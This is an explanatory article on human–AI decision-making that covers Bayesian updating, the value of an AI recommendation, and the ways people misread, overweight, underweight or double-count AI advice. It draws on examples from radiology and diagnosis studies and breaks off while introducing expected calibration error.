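# How people misuse AI recommendations, and what it costs the decision

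## What it means to use an AI recommendation well or badly

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Researchers have studied it in medical diagnosis, pretrial detention, lending, fraud detection and many smaller tasks. The aim is to make better decisions with two sources of information than with one. This often fails, partly because people misread the recommendation, rely on it too much or too little, or follow it in the cases where it is least reliable. Telling these errors apart requires a definition of good use, which probability theory provides.

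About three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. Suppose a radiologist sees a cloudy area in one lung on a chest X-ray, and a screen beside the image shows an AI's estimate of the probability that the patient has a given condition. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) put 227 professional radiologists in this position, using the records of past patients.

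The unknown fact is whether the patient has the condition. This may never be known, because most chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as their standard. The radiologist's own information is what she sees in the image, plus the patient's history, vital signs and laboratory results. The additional information helps her interpret the image. For example, a cloudy area can be fluid, pus or blood; a persistent cough points towards pus from pneumonia, and without a cough cancer becomes more likely. A signal is any information that bears on the unknown fact, including the radiologist's own reading. The AI's signal is a probability for each condition, from a 2019 model that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and uses only the image. The decision is whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

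Each kind of mistake has its cost. A false positive sends a healthy patient for needless tests, and a false negative leaves a sick one untreated. If $p$ is the probability of disease, recommending follow-up costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ on average and doing nothing costs $p\,c_{FN}$, so follow-up is the better choice when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FN}}.$$

Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' choices that the median radiologist considered a false positive half as bad as a false negative. A radiologist with that view would act once the probability of disease reached one third (odds of 1 to 2). One who considered a missed disease nine times as bad as a false alarm would act from 10% upwards. Two doctors can therefore agree on the probability of disease, decide differently, and both be using the AI well.

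### Bayes' rule and log odds

Where should $p$ come from? The prior is the probability one gives a claim before a new piece of evidence arrives, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false (20% is odds of 1 to 4):

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

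The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence turns up when the claim is true than when it is false.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 1 patient in 1,000. An AI flags 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 70. The probability of disease after a flag is still only 6.5%, because among 100,000 patients the AI flags 70 of the 100 who are sick and 999 of the 99,900 who are healthy.

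Now suppose the physician is as accurate as the AI and both raise a flag. If their errors are independent, the second flag multiplies the odds by another 70, which raises the probability to 83.1%. With a threshold of one third, neither flag alone would justify follow-up, but the two together would. Independence here means that among patients with the same true condition, a flag from one doesn't change the probability of a flag from the other. If the AI merely reproduced the physician's reading, its flag would add no information and the probability would stay at 6.5%.

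Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + \log(\text{likelihood ratio}).$$

Log odds in base 2 are measured in bits, and each added bit doubles the odds. The rare disease starts at about −10 bits and each independent flag adds a little over 6, which leaves it near −4 after one flag and a little above +2 after both. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, shows why this scale is suitable with an example that starts at even odds and adds five independent pieces of evidence, each favouring the claim by 2 to 1. The probability rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. Each piece of evidence adds one bit, but the first raises the probability by about 17 percentage points and the last by only about 3. Anyone who measured how far people move towards an AI in percentage points would therefore mistake equally strong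 evidence for weaker evidence.

### Calibration and the ideal user

Many systems show a probability instead of a flag, and then it matters whether the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted outcome happens. If they are, 70% of the cases given a 70% probability turn out true. Calibration isn't enough to make a prediction useful, though. An AI that gave every patient the overall rate of the disease would be perfectly calibrated, but a doctor couldn't use it to tell which patients were more likely to have the disease.

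A calibrated probability needs to be compared with the overall rate of the condition. If 5% of patients have a condition and the AI gives this patient a 20% chance of having it, the output is evidence for disease, even though 20% sounds reassuring. It raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:4, a likelihood ratio of almost 5.

An AI's stated confidence can be badly off. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had 23 experienced trivia players compete in teams with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind today's. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When humans and AI disagreed, picking an answer by the AI's stated confidence did about as well as chance. The probabilities people report can be off too.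 Agarwal and colleagues reran their analysis after replacing each probability a radiologist reported with how often disease was present when radiologists reported that probability, and the pattern of results held.

The ideal user is an imagined decision-maker who knows how reliable each signal is and how the signals are related, and combines them by Bayes' rule. Amin and colleagues point out that this includes knowing when the human and the AI tend to agree, and in what circumstances each is more likely to be right. No working radiologist knows all this; the ideal user is a standard for comparison. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use such a user's performance as the upper limit on what any participant in an experiment could achieve with the information supplied. The ideal user will still be wrong quite often, because she knows how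 reliable the evidence is but doesn't know the answer.

The standard measures how much people could gain by using the AI better, whoever is at fault for the shortfall. It would be unfair to use it to blame people who were never told how accurate the AI is. The reason for the shortfall does affect the remedy. Guo and colleagues suggest that someone with a false idea of the AI's accuracy may need only to see its track record, whereas someone who has the right idea and still chooses badly may need better incentives or a display that makes them think.

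Extra information never makes an ideal user's decisions worse on average, since she can always ignore it. An experiment can therefore show that people aren't using an AI's output ideally if those who see it do worse than those who don't. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did worse with the AI's output on X-rays where its prediction was uncertain, and concluded that the radiologists were not combining the evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

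### Why a bad outcome does not prove bad use

Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a radiologist, working alone, is right in 70%. They disagree about a patient, and nothing she can see marks the case as unusual. She follows the AI, which turns out to be wrong, but she still chose correctly. If the question is yes or no and their errors are independent, the AI is right and she is wrong in 27% of all cases, and the reverse happens in 7%, so the AI is right in about four out of five disagreements.

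Under a common definition in the research literature, a person relies on an AI appropriately by accepting its advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, still defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and contrasts it with strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. By the strategy-graded standard, seeing the best doctor in the world is a good decision even if the treatment fails. Suppose an AI gives identical advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By the outcome-graded definition, the loan officer should have followed the advice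 once and rejected it once, even though the officer had no way to tell the two applications apart.

Guo and colleagues argue that grading by outcome can also give the wrong diagnosis for a whole experiment. In a hypothetical example, an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A person rejects its advice on 5 of those 90 and accepts it on 9 of the other 10, so they get 86 cases right. Nine of their 14 errors come from accepting bad advice, which counts as over-reliance under the outcome definition, and the natural remedy would be to make people more suspicious of the AI. But someone who followed the AI every time would get 90 right. Unless the person can learn to tell good advice from bad, their mistake is following the AI too little.

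A perfect outcome grade doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Fok imagines two people, Avery and Blake, who can always tell when an AI is right, though it is right only 10% of the time. Both follow it in exactly those cases and otherwise rely on themselves, so their reliance is equally flawless. But Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake 50%, so Avery finishes at 82% and Blake at 55%.

A high overall accuracy doesn't settle every case, because what the AI "could be expected" to do depends on what the person can see. Fok's example is a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually right but goes wrong on snow; experienced photographers recognise the scene and override it. If the radiologist has good reason to think that the AI does badly on images like this one, its 90% average is the wrong number to go by, and following its recommendation is a mistake even if it happens to be right. Only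 someone who knows what the person knew can judge a single case, so experiments look at many cases, over which luck evens out.

### The errors, and the older words for them

Good use comes down to adding the right amount to one's log odds and acting when the total passes the threshold. Take a radiologist whose own reading gives odds of 1 to 8 (−3 bits, or 11%) and an AI output that favours disease by 8 to 1 (+3 bits). If the two rest on separate evidence, an ideal user ends at 50% and, with a threshold of one third, recommends follow-up. Things can go wrong in five ways:

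- Misreading is taking the output to say something other than what it says about the case, as when a doctor takes a flag from an AI that catches 70% of sick patients to mean a 70% chance of disease.
- Underweighting is moving one's belief less far than an ideal user would: a radiologist who treats the 3 bits as 1 ends at 20% and lets the patient go.
- Overweighting is moving it further. Treating the 3 bits as 6 does no harm here, but for a patient who began at 3% it gives 67% and a needless follow-up, where an ideal user would have stopped at 20%.
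- Double counting, or correlation neglect, is treating two signals as independent when they rest partly on the same facts; if 2 of the AI's 3 bits come from a shadow the radiologist has already taken into account, the right answer is 20% and not 50%.
- Following the AI on the wrong cases is accepting its advice where one's own judgement is better and overriding it where the AI's is, which can happen even when a person follows it about as often as they should.

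The errors can occur together. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the radiologists in their study gave the AI too little weight and also treated its output as independent of their own reading. In a given case, two such errors may cancel out. For example, a radiologist who double counts the shadow and also shrinks the AI's 3 bits to 1 happens to arrive at the right number, 20%.

Older terms come from research on automation in general, including aircraft automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator voluntarily switching the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a task without due regard for how the people left working with the automation will perform. A later chapter, *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse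 and disuse* (2002), lists several possible causes of misuse and disuse, including misjudging how useful the machine or the manual alternative is.

Misuse in this narrow sense corresponds roughly to overweighting, and disuse to underweighting. Abuse isn't an error by the user, though Parasuraman and Riley thought it could lead to both misuse and disuse. The remaining errors fit the scheme poorly. Someone who follows the AI on the wrong cases commits both misuse and disuse, and the scheme has no term for double counting. It is more convenient to use "misuse" for every way of using a signal badly. This sense is separate from the other common meaning, using AI to do harm.

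Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because nobody considered how rare the danger is when setting the alarm. The rare disease above is such a case, with 999 false flags for every 70 true ones. A flagged patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, so a physician with a threshold of one third and no other evidence is right to dismiss the flag, even though doing so may look like disuse.

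## The value of a recommendation and the loss from using it badly

The physician in the rare-disease example who rightly dismisses the flag makes the same decision she would have made without it, so the flag had no value for this decision, even though the AI is quite accurate. The value of information is the loss it prevents by improving decisions, and Amin and colleagues build their theory of human–AI collaboration on a definition like this.

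### What a signal is worth

Let $Y$ be the unknown fact and $L(Y,d)$ the loss from making decision $d$ when the fact is $Y$. Someone with no signal can do no better than make the same decision every time, choosing the one with the lowest average loss. Call that loss $L_0$. A signal $S$ lets her use a rule $\delta$ that picks a decision for each thing the signal might show. The value of the signal is the fall in expected loss under the best such rule:

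$$v(S) = L_0 - \min_{\delta} E[L(Y,\delta(S))].$$

This can't be negative, because one of the available rules is to ignore the signal and lose $L_0$ as before.

If $H$ is what the human knows and $A$ is the AI's output, the marginal value of the AI is what $A$ adds to $H$:

$$v(A\mid H) = v(A,H) - v(H).$$

This can't be negative either, since someone who has both signals can still use any rule that depends only on $H$. Both quantities assume the best possible use, but real people sometimes make worse decisions with an AI than without it.

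The two values are far apart in the rare disease example. Suppose a false alarm is 1 unit of loss and a missed case is 2, which puts the threshold for follow-up at one third. Among 100,000 patients 100 are sick, so following up no one loses 200 units. A flag from the AI alone leaves the chance of disease at 6.5%, which is below the threshold, and so does a flag from an equally accurate physician alone, so $v(A)$ and $v(H)$ are both zero. If their errors are independent, however, they jointly flag 49 of the sick patients and about 10 of the healthy ones, and a patient with two flags has an 83.1% chance of being sick. Following up those patients avoids 98 units of loss and adds about 10, so the pair of signals is worth about 88. The AI is worth the same amount to a physician who already has her own reading, although its value would be zero in a test of the AI alone.

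These values depend on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%, a single flag is enough for follow-up, and the AI alone is worth 331 units (70 cases caught at 19 each, minus 999 false alarms). Its marginal value is still zero if it reproduces the physician's reading. If its errors are independent of hers, its marginal value is 590, mostly from clearing healthy patients she would have followed up on her own flag.

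Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of a recommendation's marginal value to its standalone value can be any number from zero upwards. For the high end, they construct what amounts to an AI that reverses its answer whenever a coin lands heads, where only the human sees the coin. Neither the AI's answer nor the coin flip is useful alone, but together they are as informative as the AI's answer before any reversal.

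### The gain from help, and what misuse takes away

To see what a real person gets out of the AI, write $L_H$ for the expected loss of an ideal user who has only the human's information, and $\hat L_{HA}$ for the expected loss of the actual person who sees the AI's output too. Let $\delta^*$ be the ideal decision given both signals and $\hat\delta$ the one the person makes. Amin and colleagues' first theorem is

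$$L_H - \hat L_{HA} = v(A\mid H) - E[L(\delta^*,\hat\delta)].$$

The gain from AI help equals the AI's marginal value minus the collaboration loss, which is the expected divergence between the ideal and the actual decision. This loss is also called a behavioural penalty. The AI makes decisions worse exactly when the loss is larger than the AI's marginal value.

For squared loss, where the decision is an estimate $d$ and the loss is $(Y-d)^2$, the proof takes a few lines. The ideal estimate $m$ is the average of $Y$ given both signals. Split the person's error into two parts, $Y-d = (Y-m)+(m-d)$, and square it:

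$$E(Y-d)^2 = E(Y-m)^2 + E(m-d)^2 + 2E[(Y-m)(m-d)].$$

Once $H$ and $A$ are known, $m-d$ is a fixed number and $Y-m$ averages to zero, so the last term is zero. The person's loss is therefore the ideal user's loss plus $E(m-d)^2$. Subtracting both sides from $L_H$ gives the theorem, because $L_H$ minus the ideal user's loss is $v(A\mid H)$ by definition.

The theorem covers all Bregman losses. Each of these comes from a bowl-shaped (strictly convex) function $\phi$. When the fact $y$ and the estimate $d$ are single numbers, the loss is

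$$\phi(y) - \big[\phi(d) + \phi'(d)\,(y-d)\big].$$

This is the height of the curve at $y$ above the tangent at $d$. With $\phi(x)=x^2$, it is the squared loss. Another choice of $\phi$ gives the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. With log loss, the value of a signal is its mutual information with $Y$, the average number of bits by which it reduces uncertainty about $Y$. For all these losses, the best estimate is the average of $Y$ given the evidence, which is why the last term vanished.

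Simple right-or-wrong scoring isn't a Bregman loss, so although one can still subtract the ideal user's loss from the person's, the result no longer measures how far apart their beliefs are. A radiologist who puts the probability at 40% when the ideal user puts it at 90% incurs no extra loss if both would follow up. Guo and colleagues measure misuse by the loss it causes for a similar reason. If the human's and the AI's answers were both pure noise, every reliance level would do equally badly, so having the "wrong" one would add no loss.

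The theorem's starting point, $L_H$, assumes that the unaided person uses her own information perfectly. But an experiment compares people who have the AI with similar people who don't, and the unaided people make mistakes too. With squared loss, the measured gain is the marginal value, $v(A\mid H)$, minus the loss from the person's misuse with the AI, plus the loss from her misuse of her own information without it. So the measured gain can be larger than $v(A\mid H)$ when some of it comes from correcting errors that a perfect reader of the same X-ray would not have made.

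### Trusting the AI too little or too much: an example

Suppose someone has to estimate how far a patient's hospital stay will differ from the average. The units are chosen so that the true difference $Y$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The person's own reading $H$ and the AI's output $A$ each equal $Y$ plus an independent error with variance 1. Precision is one divided by the variance, so the prior, the human and the AI all have precision 1.

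An ideal user weights each source by its precision. With only her own reading $H$, she would estimate $H/2$, halfway between her reading and the average, with an expected squared error of 0.5. With the AI's recommendation $A$ as well, she would estimate $(H+A)/3$, and the error would fall to 0.33. The AI's marginal value to her is the difference, one sixth. Its value to someone with no reading of their own would be one half, three times as much. The AI adds less for her, even though the two signals share no errors, because her own reading has already removed some of the uncertainty.

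Now let the person treat the AI as $k$ times as precise as it is. Her estimate becomes $(H+kA)/(2+k)$. The error in this estimate is $(e_H + k\,e_A - Y)/(2+k)$, where $e_H$ and $e_A$ are the errors in the two signals, and since all three quantities have variance 1 the expected loss is

$$\frac{2+k^2}{(2+k)^2}.$$

| $k$ | How far she moves from her own estimate towards the AI's output | Expected loss | Gain over deciding alone | Collaboration loss |
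|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI ignored) | 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 11% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1 (ideal) | 33% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 82% | 0.69 | −0.19 | 0.35 |

Underweighting the AI's recommendation reduces the gain from it, but even someone who ignores the AI completely is no worse off than before. Overweighting also reduces the gain at first, but at $k=4$ the gain is gone, and beyond that the person would decide better without the AI. As $k$ grows without limit, her loss approaches 1, the same as if she knew nothing and always guessed the average.

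For squared loss there is a simple rule behind these figures. The marginal value turns out to equal the average squared distance that an ideal user's estimate moves when she sees the AI's output. If a person always moves $c$ times as far as the ideal user, she misses the ideal estimate by $(1-c)$ times that distance, so her collaboration loss is $(1-c)^2\,v(A\mid H)$ and her gain is

$$c\,(2-c)\;v(A\mid H).$$

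A person who moves half as far as she should still gets 75% of the recommendation's value. If she moves twice as far as she should, she gets none of it, and moving any further does harm. At $k=0.25$, she moves a third as far as she should and gets five ninths of the value.

Underweighting is also harmless under losses other than squared loss. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, credits earlier economists with proving that a person whose belief always falls between the prior and the ideal posterior never does worse, on average, than with no information. This holds because the advantage of one decision over another changes linearly with the probability. If switching decisions looks worthwhile at a belief partway to the ideal one, it is at least as worthwhile at the ideal one, so the only possible mistake is failing to switch when it would help.

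Overreacting to evidence, however, can leave someone worse off than not having it. In Whitmeyer's example, a bet pays 20 if a claim is true and loses 30 if it is false, so it is worth taking only if the claim's probability is above 60%. The prior is 50%, and a piece of evidence should raise it to 56%. Someone who overreacts and reaches 62.5% takes the bet and loses about 1.9 on average. Without the evidence, she would have declined the bet and lost nothing. Larger stakes can make this loss arbitrarily large.

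Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed data from ChatBench, a large experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They estimate that the workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight an ideal user would. The workers' accuracy still rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Those paired with GPT-4o, a model well behind today's, reached 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone reached 88.4%. An ideal user could do at least as well as the AI by copying it, so the collaboration loss in that group was at least 3.3 percentage points.

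### Why a better AI need not mean better decisions

Developers usually report how well a model does alone, which is closer to $v(A)$ than to $v(A\mid H)$. An improvement can raise $v(A)$ without raising $v(A\mid H)$ if the AI has become better at things the human already knew. For example, suppose a doctor has three independent cues of precision 1, with the same prior as in the hospital example. One AI has a single cue that she lacks, and another has two of her three cues. The second AI is better alone, with a loss of 0.33 against 0.50 for the first. But an ideal user with the doctor's knowledge would lose 0.20 with the first AI and 0.25 with the second, which is the same as with no AI.

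Amin and colleagues point out that the two terms in their theorem aren't independent, and that people may misuse an AI more severely when its marginal value is higher. Kong and colleagues find conditions under which a person who counts shared evidence twice becomes less accurate as the AI becomes more capable. Underweighting a signal never makes it worse than having no signal, but it can make a better signal less useful than a poorer one. In Whitmeyer's bet, for example, a person might always move half as far as she should from the 50% prior. If a signal moves the ideal probability to either 0% or 75%, she reaches 62.5% in the 75% case and takes the bet, so she earns 5 on average, as much as an ideal user would. A finer signal splits the 75% cases into some at 62.5% and some at 87.5%. When the ideal probability is 62.5%, she reaches only 56% and declines a bet she should have taken, so her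 average falls to about 4.6.

Accuracy is an incomplete measure of $v(A)$ because an AI can also state how confident it is in its answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which every AI was right 66% of the time, but the AIs differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is no better than chance). The accuracy of human and AI together, relative to the better of the two alone, rose by about 2 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in AUC.

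Marginal value also seems to be the better guide in practice. In an experiment reported in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people's performance improved more with the AI model that added more to the information in their own decisions. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) argue in *The Value of AI Advice* that a model with worse overall performance can be the better adviser to an expert if it is strong where she is weak.

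Standalone performance still matters. In ChatBench, GPT-4o was about 10 points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b, a small open model, and the gain from its help was about 8 points larger. Kong and colleagues attribute nearly all of the difference in gain to the models' capability. A jump of this size over people who are right 61% of the time will usually add a lot that they didn't know. The standalone score is a poorer guide when the users are experts and look at the same image as the AI.

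### Nobody knows what the ideal user knows

No real doctor knows exactly how her own errors are related to the AI's, and lack of skill is not the only reason. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers fixed rules that turn the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes-or-no answer. It proves that any such rule is less accurate than the least accurate party in some settings, unless the rule always follows the same party or departs from that party only when another is completely certain.

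A small invented case shows how this can happen. A physician and an AI each give 15 patients a probability of disease:

| Patients | Physician | AI | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90% | all sick |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | healthy |
| 1 | 40% | 90% | healthy |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 2 sick, 2 healthy |

Both are perfectly calibrated, and with a cut-off at 50% each classifies 12 patients correctly. Following whichever is more confident, or averaging the two probabilities, gives the wrong answer in both disagreements and gets 11 right. An ideal user gets 13 right because she knows that, in this example, the patient is healthy whenever the two disagree. Calibration measures how often each party is right when it says 90%, but not how often it is right when it says 90% and the other party says 40%.

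If the relationship between the signals is unknown, perhaps we should judge people by a standard that doesn't require knowing it. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) develops one. Its decision-maker understands each source separately but doesn't know how the sources are correlated, and she wants the best worst-case result. When there are two possible facts and two possible actions, she should use the single best source and ignore the rest.

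In one example, a treatment is worth 30 to a patient with Covid and −20 to a patient with flu, and half the patients have each disease. Cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, while fever occurs in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. Treating everyone who coughs yields 8.5 on average whatever the correlation between the symptoms, and no rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee as much. If the goal is the best guaranteed average when the correlation is unknown, a doctor who ignores an AI weaker than herself may be acting sensibly.

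That is a fair defence of the doctor, but the loss remains. If cough and fever were independent among patients with the same disease, someone who knew this would also treat patients with neither symptom, and would get 8.75. The difference of 0.25 is the value of finding out. Peng and colleagues point out that methods that combine predictions successfully rely either on independent errors or on past cases that show how the predictions and outcomes are related. A hospital could collect such cases even though no single doctor could learn the pattern from memory. Researchers can use them to estimate the ideal user's performance without assuming that anyone in the experiment reasons like her.

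*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which there was a right answer that participants could be uncertain about. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 7 had clearly given participants enough information in every condition to work out the best response. In the other studies, falling short of the ideal user can't show that people reasoned badly. The paper also argues that this standard is useful even if nobody is perfectly rational, because it is a known point from which to measure how far people fall short, not a prediction that they will meet it.

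### Effort has a cost

The definitions above hold $H$ fixed. In practice, a doctor decides how much information to gather, and an AI can change that decision. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies a perfectly rational user who sees the AI's advice first and then pays for any further information she wants.

In their example, 10% of patients are severely ill and gain 3 from a treatment, 30% are at low risk and gain 1, and 60% have a condition that makes the treatment harmful and lose 3. Without an AI, the doctor does some diagnostic testing. Her decisions are then worth 0.364 per patient, and subtracting the testing cost of 0.244 leaves 0.120. With an AI that identifies the severe cases without error, she treats those patients and no longer finds it worthwhile to test the others, so they go untreated. Her decisions are now worth 0.300, which is 17.6% less, but she spends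 nothing on testing, so the net value rises from 0.120 to 0.300. The low-risk patients lose out, because her tests would sometimes have picked them out for treatment.

So a rational person can decide worse with an AI, and a researcher who looked only at the decisions would count this as misuse. This doesn't contradict the claim that information never hurts an ideal user, because the doctor with the AI ends up with less information of her own. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of information costs, the effect can't occur when there are only two possibilities, such as a disease being present or absent, though it can with three or more.

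Wolczynski and colleagues count effort as part of the loss when they define the value of advice, because experts spend time reconciling contradictory advice with their own judgment. They compare this with having two radiologists read every image, which improves accuracy but hasn't been widely adopted in the US because of the cost. Including effort is right if the question is whether a hospital should buy the system. If the question is what happens to patients, it is better to leave effort out and record separately what the doctors stopped checking. The value can be positive by one measure and negative by the other, as in Chen and colleagues' example, because the patient is affected by the decision but not by the doctor's effort in making it.

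### Whose loss is it?

A person may also have goals other than the one the researcher scores. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, argue that a recommendation can change what people want as well as what they believe. For example, a judge may hesitate to overrule a high-risk assessment, and a doctor may fear the consequences of departing from a recommended procedure.

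Suppose a doctor considers a missed disease twice as bad as a false alarm, so she follows up patients whose chance of disease is at least 33%. If missing a disease that the AI had flagged would bring her a complaint or a lawsuit, she may treat that miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, which lowers her threshold for flagged patients to 20%. If two patients each have a 25% chance of disease given all the evidence, and the AI flagged only one, she follows up only that one. She has read the AI correctly and given it the right weight. Neither decision is a mistake given how she weighs the outcomes, but the flagged patient gets a follow-up that is needless by her usual 33% threshold.

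In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, such preferences make people respond too strongly to recommendations, and an algorithm that sometimes withholds its recommendation can lead to better decisions. If we score decisions by patients' interests, the loss to patients is real, and comparing the doctor with the ideal user measures it correctly. But its cause is what the doctor is held responsible for, so teaching her about probability would not help.

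The same problem arises in the laboratory. Of the 39 studies examined in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, 25 paid participants by one rule and analysed their answers by another, so a participant who did what was best for her pay could look careless in the results. Using the same rule for both solves this in an experiment, but someone must still decide how bad a missed tumour is compared with a needless biopsy, and until then $v(S)$ has no single value. For unclear payoffs, the 2025 framework of Guo and colleagues includes a check across all proper scoring rules, the payment schemes under which people do best by stating their true beliefs.

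## Misreading what the AI says

Using an AI's output well means understanding what it says before deciding how much weight to give it. People can make mistakes at either step. Misreading the output is easy to confuse with giving it too much or too little weight, because all three errors leave people with the wrong probability.

Suppose a chatbot answers a yes-or-no question with "probably yes", and its "probably" answers are right 60% of the time. A person with no opinion of her own should then be 60% confident that the answer is yes. If she takes "probably" to mean 90%, she sees 3.2 bits of evidence instead of 0.6. She may also distrust chatbots and count only half of that evidence, which leaves her 75% confident. She has overestimated the evidence and then given it too little weight. A researcher who looked only at her final answer would conclude that she gives the chatbot too much weight,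 and might advise her to be more sceptical, which would make her worse at using any AI that displays plain numbers. To separate the two errors, researchers can ask people how likely the AI's answer is to be right, as well as what they would decide.

### Scores, flags and base rates

The simplest misreading is to treat a score as a yes-or-no answer. If an AI gives a patient a 40% chance of disease and the doctor reads this as "no disease", she uses only the fact that 40% is below 50%. If the threshold for follow-up is a one-third chance of disease and she has no other evidence, she should have recommended it. She would also treat patients at 49% and 51% as opposites, although the evidence about them is almost the same.

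Chatbots usually give an answer without showing the model's probability that it is correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes an invented example in which a language model gives option C of a multiple-choice question a probability of 46%. That is the highest of the four options, so the chatbot answers C and explains why, although C is more likely to be wrong than right. A reader who sees only the explanation puts the chance that C is correct at 95%.

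A flag doesn't include the base rate, so the reader has to supply it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) repeats a standard example. Mammograms catch 80% of breast cancers and wrongly flag 10% of healthy women, and 1% of the women screened have cancer. A positive result then means a 7% chance of cancer, but physicians often say 80%. The result multiplies the odds of cancer by 8 (3 bits of evidence), while going from 1% to 80% would take a factor of about 400 (8.6 bits). By this measure, these physicians greatly overweight the test, but they do so because they mistake its detection rate for the chance of cancer.

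A stated probability depends on a base rate too, namely the one in the AI's training data. If the disease was more common there than among the patients at hand, the probability is too high, and the reader has to correct it:

$$\text{correct odds} = \text{AI's odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of the disease here}}{\text{odds of the disease in the training data}}.$$

Suppose 90% of the training cases had dengue fever (odds of 9 to 1) and the AI gives a new patient a 95% chance of dengue (19 to 1). The patient's symptoms only about doubled the odds. If 1 in 1,000 people with such symptoms has dengue where the patient lives, the correct probability is about 0.2%.

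In an experiment, von Felten and colleagues generated artificial patients with a cold, influenza or dengue and trained two models, one on equal numbers of each disease and one on data that was about 90% dengue. They asked 46 adults in the UK to diagnose patients from ten symptoms that all three diseases can cause. The instructions described colds as the most prevalent human disease, influenza as common and dengue as very rare, with six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. For each model, participants diagnosed 60 patients, first alone and then with the model's advice. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right exactly half the time.

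Before seeing any advice, participants chose influenza about as often as a cold, which the researchers count as base-rate neglect. They chose dengue about 0.6 times as often as a cold, and the researchers see no notable neglect there because the rate was lower, but anyone who believed the description should hardly ever have chosen dengue. Advice from the balanced model lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the dengue-heavy model raised them by more than half. Participants using the dengue-heavy model also chose dengue more and more often before they saw the advice, so they seem to have picked up the AI's base rate.

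The researchers also report that people made poor use of the dengue-heavy model's correct advice. When a participant was wrong and the AI was right, the participant switched 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% with the dengue-heavy one. The researchers suggest that some people noticed the bias and stopped listening. This result is hard to interpret because the artificial patients didn't follow the disease rates in the instructions. In the balanced condition, the three diseases were evenly spread. A participant who relied on the instructions' rates was right to reject nearly every dengue diagnosis, but the scoring counted this as a mistake whenever the patient did have dengue.

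### Wording, length and tone

Most people now get AI advice as text and have to judge from the text how reliable it is. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this. They gave language models short trivia questions and multiple-choice questions from a standard test of academic and professional knowledge, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its own answer. Each model then explained its answer. The researchers showed people the explanation without the probability and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The 301 participants each judged 40 answers.

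The researchers compared both sets of probabilities, the model's and the readers', with how often the answers were right. The expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by their probability and averages the gaps between probability and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{mean probability}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\,\big|,$$

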